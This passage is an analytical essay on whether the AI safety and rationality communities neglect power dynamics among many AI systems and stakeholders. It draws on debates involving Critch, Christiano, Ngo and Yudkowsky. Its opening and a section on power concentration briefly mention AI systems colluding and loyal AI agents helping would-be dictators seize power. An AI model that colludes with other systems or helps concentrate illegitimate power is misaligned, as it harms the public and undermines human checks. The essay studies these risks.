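*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) covers miscoordination, conflict and collusion among AI systems, and contributing factors such as selection pressures and a lack of trust. Hammond and colleagues note that other surveys of AI risk focus mainly on individual systems. *Colosseum* (2026) is about auditing cooperating AI agents for collusion. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which Singapore's AI safety institute published in July 2026, includes "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles for managing risks from AI agents.

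Concern about power has also spread well beyond the two communities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, who rated 24 risks in late 2025. Competitive dynamics, which belong to X, and power centralization, which is closer to Y, were among the five risks they expected to do the most severe harm within five years.

### Research on who ends up in charge

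Researchers who work on extreme power concentration study what happens if AI systems obey their operators and only a few people operate them. A member of EuroSafeAI, a group that works on the problem, used coups to explain the danger on LessWrong. People who want to seize power have usually needed many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or stall. Loyal AI agents would remove that obstacle. Automation would also reduce workers' power, as in gradual disempowerment.

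The EuroSafeAI member suggested requiring several parties to authorize important actions, building AI systems that follow the law and not just their operator, and giving AI systems different allegiances so that they check one another. These measures are Y by Christiano's definition because they concern the balance of power. But their purpose is closer to X's, since almost everyone except the would-be dictator benefits if nobody can seize control. The communities could therefore do more Y without choosing who should gain power, which weakens one reason for avoiding it.

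The same post estimated that perhaps a dozen people work on the problem full-time and called this far too few, though it said most people seemed to agree the concern was large. The estimate comes from someone who wants to recruit, and it is unclear whether it includes research on gradual disempowerment. But even several dozen would be a small field. In 2024, Critch was still complaining that EA underrated extinction in a multipolar world.

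### Seeking power without understanding it

In 2024, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, made what looks like the opposite complaint, arguing on LessWrong that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. AI safety advocates had been involved in founding three leading AI companies. In his view, most of the regulation they proposed would let AI safety people decide which models to allow.

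Ngo expected resistance because outsiders can't easily tell whether someone is accumulating power for good reasons. He recommended more work that the public would see as legitimate, such as informing people about AI and designing safeguards against concentrated power. He also wanted advocates to care more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI.

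Several commenters replied that Ngo's own employer was seeking far more power than the community was, and that much of what he described were attempts to stop it. One pointed out that asking the US government to restrict AI gives a person hardly any power. Another doubted that AI safety seeks more power than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society, and thought Ngo's comparison relied more on "vibes" than facts. Ngo answered that he had only made the claim about "most other advocacy groups", and admitted that movements are hard to compare.

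Participants also disagreed about whether a single community exists. A commenter observed that Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, could not receive grants from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. Ngo replied that Episcopalians and Baptists also consider themselves very different, but outsiders see both simply as Protestants.

These replies weaken the claim that AI safety is unusually power-seeking, but they don't show that it avoids seeking power. Founding companies and lobbying for laws shift the balance of power, even when the people involved believe that everyone will benefit. This counts against Christiano's view that the communities did little to shift it.

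Critch's three-part division helps show how both complaints could be right. People can take actions that affect power while doing little to understand it. It is harder to establish whether this happened in AI safety. Ngo's main example was a campaign by some advocates against open-source AI. He believed it helped turn "e/acc", a loose group of people online who want AI to advance as fast as possible, into an organized political force, and he called this "a massive own goal".

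One commenter thought the two sides would have clashed anyway because they wanted opposite things. If so, better analysis might have predicted the fight without preventing it. Another commenter later considered Ngo's post much less valuable than it had seemed in 2024, because he had underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue.

In a talk before the 2024 US election, Ngo made a complaint closer to Critch's. He said EA thinks about AI's long-term future but pays too little attention to the next 20 years of politics, and he called for "high-quality sociopolitical thinking" grounded in history. As an example, he described two camps within AI safety. One fears anarchy, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and wants central control. The other fears concentrated power and wants control of AI spread widely. He thought both had reasonable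 concerns and worried that they would divide along party lines.

In the same talk, Ngo blamed regulation for Europe's slow growth and showed a graph on which the US economy had grown by about 55% since 2000 and the EU's by about 35%. A commenter pointed out that the US population had grown by about 20% over that time and the EU's by only 5%. Output per person had therefore grown by about 29% in both places (1.55/1.20 ≈ 1.35/1.05 ≈ 1.29), which left almost no difference for regulation to explain. A second commenter cited studies that found a widening gap in productivity, and the first conceded that the historical figures vary widely between sources.

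Ngo had warned his audience that he was far outside his expertise. The exchange is mildly encouraging about the communities, since people who supposedly neglect politics checked a political argument in the comments and then checked the correction. But they were checking growth rates, a task that suits people who are good with numbers. Predicting how supporters of open-source AI will respond to an attack takes a different skill, and the people Critch had in mind have practiced it far more.

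## Whether bias explains the neglect

Critch's third premise is that bias, rather than good judgement, explains the neglect. In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, he proposed five causes. He labelled two as based partly on facts others can check, and three as based on his experience, observation or speculation.

### Deliberate silence

The best-supported cause Critch gives for the neglect is that influential writers in the rationality community deliberately avoided discussing competition over AI for a time. He labeled this cause "self-evidently important considerations based on somewhat-publicly verifiable facts/trends". The writers feared that companies and governments would start to worry about whose values powerful AI would serve, and might go to war over it, "ideologically or physically". The Singularity Institute accounted for a significant share of public discussion of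 AI's future at the time, so these writers had some reason to think their words mattered.

Critch quoted a remark from a semi-private group in which Yudkowsky recalled a fragile sense of common purpose among people working on alignment. Yudkowsky said he had to defend it "every time some wise fool sniffed and said 'Friendly to who?'" ("Friendly AI" was his term for AI that is good for humanity.) He blamed Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, for destroying that common purpose, though he said someone with far less money might have done so anyway. Critch thought silence about whom AI would be friendly to no longer had a purpose, because companies and governments were already competing.

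One commenter thought Critch had been too lenient with the communities, because it was "blindingly obvious in 1995" that competition would shape the outcome. Christiano objected to the use of the quotation from Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky was complaining that Musk had tried to change who would hold power, not that people were studying how contests for power unfold.

AI risk thinkers were never completely silent about power, as Yudkowsky's early writing shows. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that an AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, partly to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting instructions. He asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. Because he would not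 want them to build in their own doctrine, he concluded that he should not build in his.

His answer to "Friendly to who?" was therefore "everyone". But he reached it by setting aside any project whose builders simply wanted to take over the world, and someone studying power would have started with those projects. He admitted that he didn't know whether the more careful projects would have anything to fight over, and thought at most one careful project existed.

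People who avoid a subject because it might start a war clearly think it matters, so their silence isn't a bias in the usual sense, but it can mislead newcomers. According to *Politics is an EA blindspot* (2025), a forum post about party politics, members of EA often defer to senior figures, and newcomers to the forum see no sign that anyone cares about politics. The topic then comes up less, people think about it less, and nobody feels allowed to call it a top priority. Some readers made a similar inference when they told Critch that the communities' lack of interest was evidence against his topic.

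Some people still wanted to avoid public discussion after Critch's essay, but by then they had to argue for silence. In a later LessWrong thread, *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, one commenter opposed any public discussion of the company's impact because it might start a culture war. Another had once acted as if a "benevolent conspiracy" knew which conversations were safe to have, but had stopped believing in it. Someone who had worked at OpenAI for over five years also favored public discussion, although the subject often made them anxious.

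### Irritation at "whose values?"

Critch drew his next explanation for the neglect from personal experience, which he thought many readers had probably shared. In graduate school, around 2010–2013, he often told other students that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Many replied with questions such as "Yes, but who gets to decide how safe it should be?" These questions almost always drew the conversation away from extinction, and he learned to resist people who asked them. By 2015 he had come to think that conflicts among stakeholders could contribute to extinction. When he said so, he felt he met the same "immune response" he used to have.

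In Christiano's experience, by contrast, most alignment researchers readily agreed when someone described how conflict among stakeholders could lead to catastrophe, and often made the argument themselves. He found that they resisted when someone seemed "eager to get started on the fighting".

Resistance is reasonable toward people who really are changing the subject, but it becomes a bias when it extends to someone who is explaining how extinction might happen. Critch and Christiano disagreed about how often this bias occurs, and both were generalizing from their own conversations.

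### Aversion to politics

Critch labeled this cause "observation + speculation". It centers on *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), one of the most quoted essays on LessWrong, in which Yudkowsky advised writers not to illustrate points about science or rationality with examples from current politics. He argued that humans evolved in conditions where being on the wrong side of a political argument could get them killed, and that they therefore treat arguments as soldiers, supporting every argument on their own side and attacking every one on the other.

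Yudkowsky took his example from AI research. If all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, was Nixon a pacifist? The puzzle is about reasoning from conflicting rules, but he argued that it may distract Republican students or make them feel unwelcome. He advised writers whose point is political to use a remote case, such as Louis XVI. He added that he was not telling people to be apolitical, and called politics an important domain for individuals to apply their rationality to.

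Critch acknowledged all this but was concerned about how readers had responded. Yudkowsky's essay begins, "People go funny in the head when talking about politics", and readers who fear that this applies to them may avoid the subject, get less practice and become worse at it, while the community increasingly attracts people who dislike politics. Critch counted 32 posts that cited the essay and had each earned at least 32 points on LessWrong. He also knew at least five people in the community who found it hard to think about topics on which their friends or co-workers disagreed with them.

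The count shows that the essay was well known, but not that it made anyone avoid politics. The posts that cite it include one on the value of voting and Critch's own essay. Christiano replied that people mostly use the slogan to argue against doing politics, not against thinking about politics as something others might do and "thereby destroy the world".

Other observers have supported Critch on this point. *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer*, a LessWrong post from January 2012, described an "unintentional creep" from Yudkowsky's advice about examples to a general norm against politics. Thirteen years later, *Politics is an EA blindspot* blamed the slogan for contributing to a "general allergy to politics", while noting that Yudkowsky's essay doesn't advise one. These are also impressions, but they come from different people at different times.

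The 2025 post also suggests reasons for staying out of politics other than an allergy to it. EA tends to look for problems that receive little public attention, and party politics receives plenty. One commenter called it "a pretty saturated field". Another thought that many members work on politics but keep quiet about it on the forum because the EA label is toxic in some circles. If so, anyone who judges the communities by their public writing will overestimate the neglect.

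### Loyalty to a simple case, and problems without solutions

Critch's fourth cause comes from MIRI's early work. Its 2015 research agenda dealt with one AI system acting for one principal, the person or group it serves. Critch labeled this a publicly verifiable fact and thought the choice sensible, since mathematicians learn to begin with the simplest nontrivial case.

Critch labeled the next step in his argument "speculation". At the time, prominent researchers were dismissing AI risk altogether, and Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. MIRI's supporters had to keep insisting that a powerful AI system could have the wrong goals, and they may have become too attached to the idea of a single system. One commenter gave this explanation more weight than Critch did, reasoning that LessWrong has many lay readers, who may favor simpler problems.

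The last cause, which Critch labeled "personal experience / reflections", is a habit of treating a problem as unreal until someone can see how to solve it. People used to ask MIRI what a solution to alignment would look like, and when they heard there wasn't one yet, they decided that alignment was "not a real problem" rather than a difficult one. Critch thought research on helping AI systems cooperate was in the same position. One commenter found his essay "so abstract" and asked what action to take, which might be an instance of this habit or just a reasonable question.

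This habit does not easily explain why the communities would neglect multi/multi dynamics in particular. They took up alignment when it had no visible solution, so they were evidently less prone to it than most people.

Critch also listed influences that worked the other way. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky tried to help readers think about situations with many agents. Some MIRI researchers had developed "reflective oracles", a mathematical tool for the same purpose. Critch thought the tool had little effect on the wider community, and a commenter had not seen anyone mention it in years. Christiano pointed out that these influences concern how conflicts work, not who should win them, which fits his view that the communities avoided only the second subject.

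### Fear of manipulation

In his reply to Christiano, Critch sketched a causal model that begins with fear, disgust or anger at being manipulated. These feelings strengthen people's commitment to careful reasoning, which makes them more skilled at thinking about power. Critch thought this was probably why the communities do better at it than mainstream AI researchers. But the same feelings lead some people to avoid the subject, which makes them less skilled. According to Critch, these effects make it easy for a filter bubble to form in which people ignore power dynamics and count on single-stakeholder alignment to save the world.

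He also explained how the avoidance might spread. People feel manipulated when somebody acts to shift the balance of power, so they avoid such actions. They then avoid working out which actions would be best, and even learning how power works. Christiano found it very plausible that fear leads to a lack of skill in contests over who should have power, but thought this was "kind of a stretch" for the study of conflict.

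In this model, fear could make the communities better or worse at thinking about power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fear adds 1 point to everyone's skill by making them more careful, but avoidance lowers the skill of avoiders by 3 points. If 20% of people are avoiders, average skill rises by 0.4 points (1 − 0.2 × 3). If half are, it falls by 0.5. The effects cancel out if one third are avoiders. Critch had no estimate of the real share or of either effect.

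He also defined a variable for disdain toward people who are skilled at thinking about power, but it appears in none of the four effects he listed. It could easily matter, since people rarely learn from those they look down on. Adding it would make a negative total more likely. As it stands, the model can account for a community being either good or bad at thinking about power, so neither outcome would be evidence against it.

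Critch proposed keeping the commitment to reasoning and calibrating the fear better, partly by allowing more discussion of power among many stakeholders.

### Mistakes and conflicts

A commenter suggested a different bias, based on a distinction the blogger Scott Alexander popularized in *Conflict vs. Mistake* (2018). Mistake theorists treat politics like medicine, with everyone a doctor arguing about how to diagnose an ill state. Conflict theorists treat politics as war between groups with opposed interests, so they think power matters more than debate. Alexander, who credited the idea to one of his readers, thought mistake theory was probably more useful but was less sure than he had been. Richard Ngo disagreed with that view a few weeks later in *In defence of conflict theory* (2018).

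The commenter thought the communities lean strongly toward mistake theory, and that both outlooks can serve as emotional defenses. Mistake theorists avoid the thought that some people will not listen to reason, while conflict theorists avoid the thought that their enemies may have understandable motives and be hurting too. Mistake theorists would rather not believe that some disputes will end in a fight no matter how well people argue, as they will if power really matters.

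Another commenter was surprised by this, since a standard thought experiment in the communities is about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. That AI is dangerous because it is so much more powerful than humanity. But the example involves no struggle among humans, so someone could worry about it constantly and still avoid politics.

Many multi/multi problems don't fit either outlook. Two companies may race even though both would prefer to slow down, because they have no way to make a deal. Neither has to be confused or want to harm the other. A preference for mistake theory might therefore explain why people avoid contests over who should have power, but it doesn't explain well why they neglect failures to bargain.

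### Explanations without bias

Commenters on Critch's essay also offered explanations that involve no bias. One expected humanity to have to solve both alignment and the problem of how people will use AI in a competitive world, but worked on alignment because they had "nothing intelligent to say" about the other problem. A second thought the generic explanation "it is harder so fewer people do it" was enough. A third was excited about research on cooperation but unsure whether it would achieve more than alignment research. This commenter attributed any disagreement with Critch to particular claims, not to an aversion to politics.

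These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Specialization | People who work on other topics still call this one important and want someone to study it |
| Difficulty | People also avoid equally hard problems that have no political content |
| Disagreement about claims | People who expect many powerful AI systems study how they will interact |
| Bias | People take less interest in the same problem when its author presents it as political |

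Specialization could explain the first commenter's position, but not why readers told Critch that his topic probably didn't matter. Disagreement about claims could explain the position of people who expect one AI system to dominate the world. It explains the 2020 survey less well, because researchers had studied war less than their own estimates warranted.

The commenter who favored difficulty as the explanation compared two standard games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other. In the stag hunt, the players do best by hunting together, but anyone who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. The commenter said the prisoner's dilemma has attracted more research because the stag hunt involves more agents. But the textbook versions of both games have two players, so the comparison doesn't show that researchers avoid larger groups. The commenter also noted that posts about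 voting theory are popular on LessWrong. Voting is political and involves many people, so its popularity counts against both difficulty and a general aversion to politics as explanations.

One forecast from the discussion of *Politics is an EA blindspot* suggests that some useful political thinking is easy. Before the 2024 US election, a participant spent an hour or two on research and predicted that international aid would be about $16 billion higher over the next presidential term under Kamala Harris than under Donald Trump. The forecast got the direction right, though it did not anticipate the much more drastic cuts of 2025, which the post says surprised most people. This is only one forecast, and people are more likely to mention the ones that came true.

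Researchers could test for bias more directly by giving LessWrong readers the same bargaining problem in two versions, one about programs sharing bandwidth and one about rival governments sharing control of AI. If readers judged the second version less worth studying, or reasoned about it less well, that would support Critch. If they treated both alike, aversion to politics would look like a weak explanation.

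### How much the neglect proves

Even a partial bias would weaken the case of the readers who dismissed Critch's topic because the communities neglect it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful community neglects a topic with probability 0.8 if it is unimportant and 0.2 if it is important. The community's neglect is then 4 to 1 evidence against importance, and someone who gave the topic a 50% chance of being important should lower that to 20%.

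If bias raises those probabilities to 0.9 for an unimportant topic and 0.8 for an important one, the ratio is only 1.125 to 1, and the probability that the topic is important falls from 50% to about 47%. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that the community is biased should average the biased and unbiased cases. Neglect then has a probability of 0.85 if the topic is unimportant and 0.5 if it is important. The ratio is 1.7 to 1, and the probability that the topic is important falls to about 37%. Even a suspicion of bias therefore considerably weakens the readers' argument.

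People also often avoid important topics because the topics are hard or because they are better at something else. Critch therefore doesn't need bias to answer these readers, because several of the innocent explanations offered against him could also explain why people neglect an important topic. Neglect is strong evidence against the topic's importance only if people examined the case for multi/multi dynamics and found it weak. They could then explain what was wrong with it, and their reasons would be better evidence than the neglect itself.
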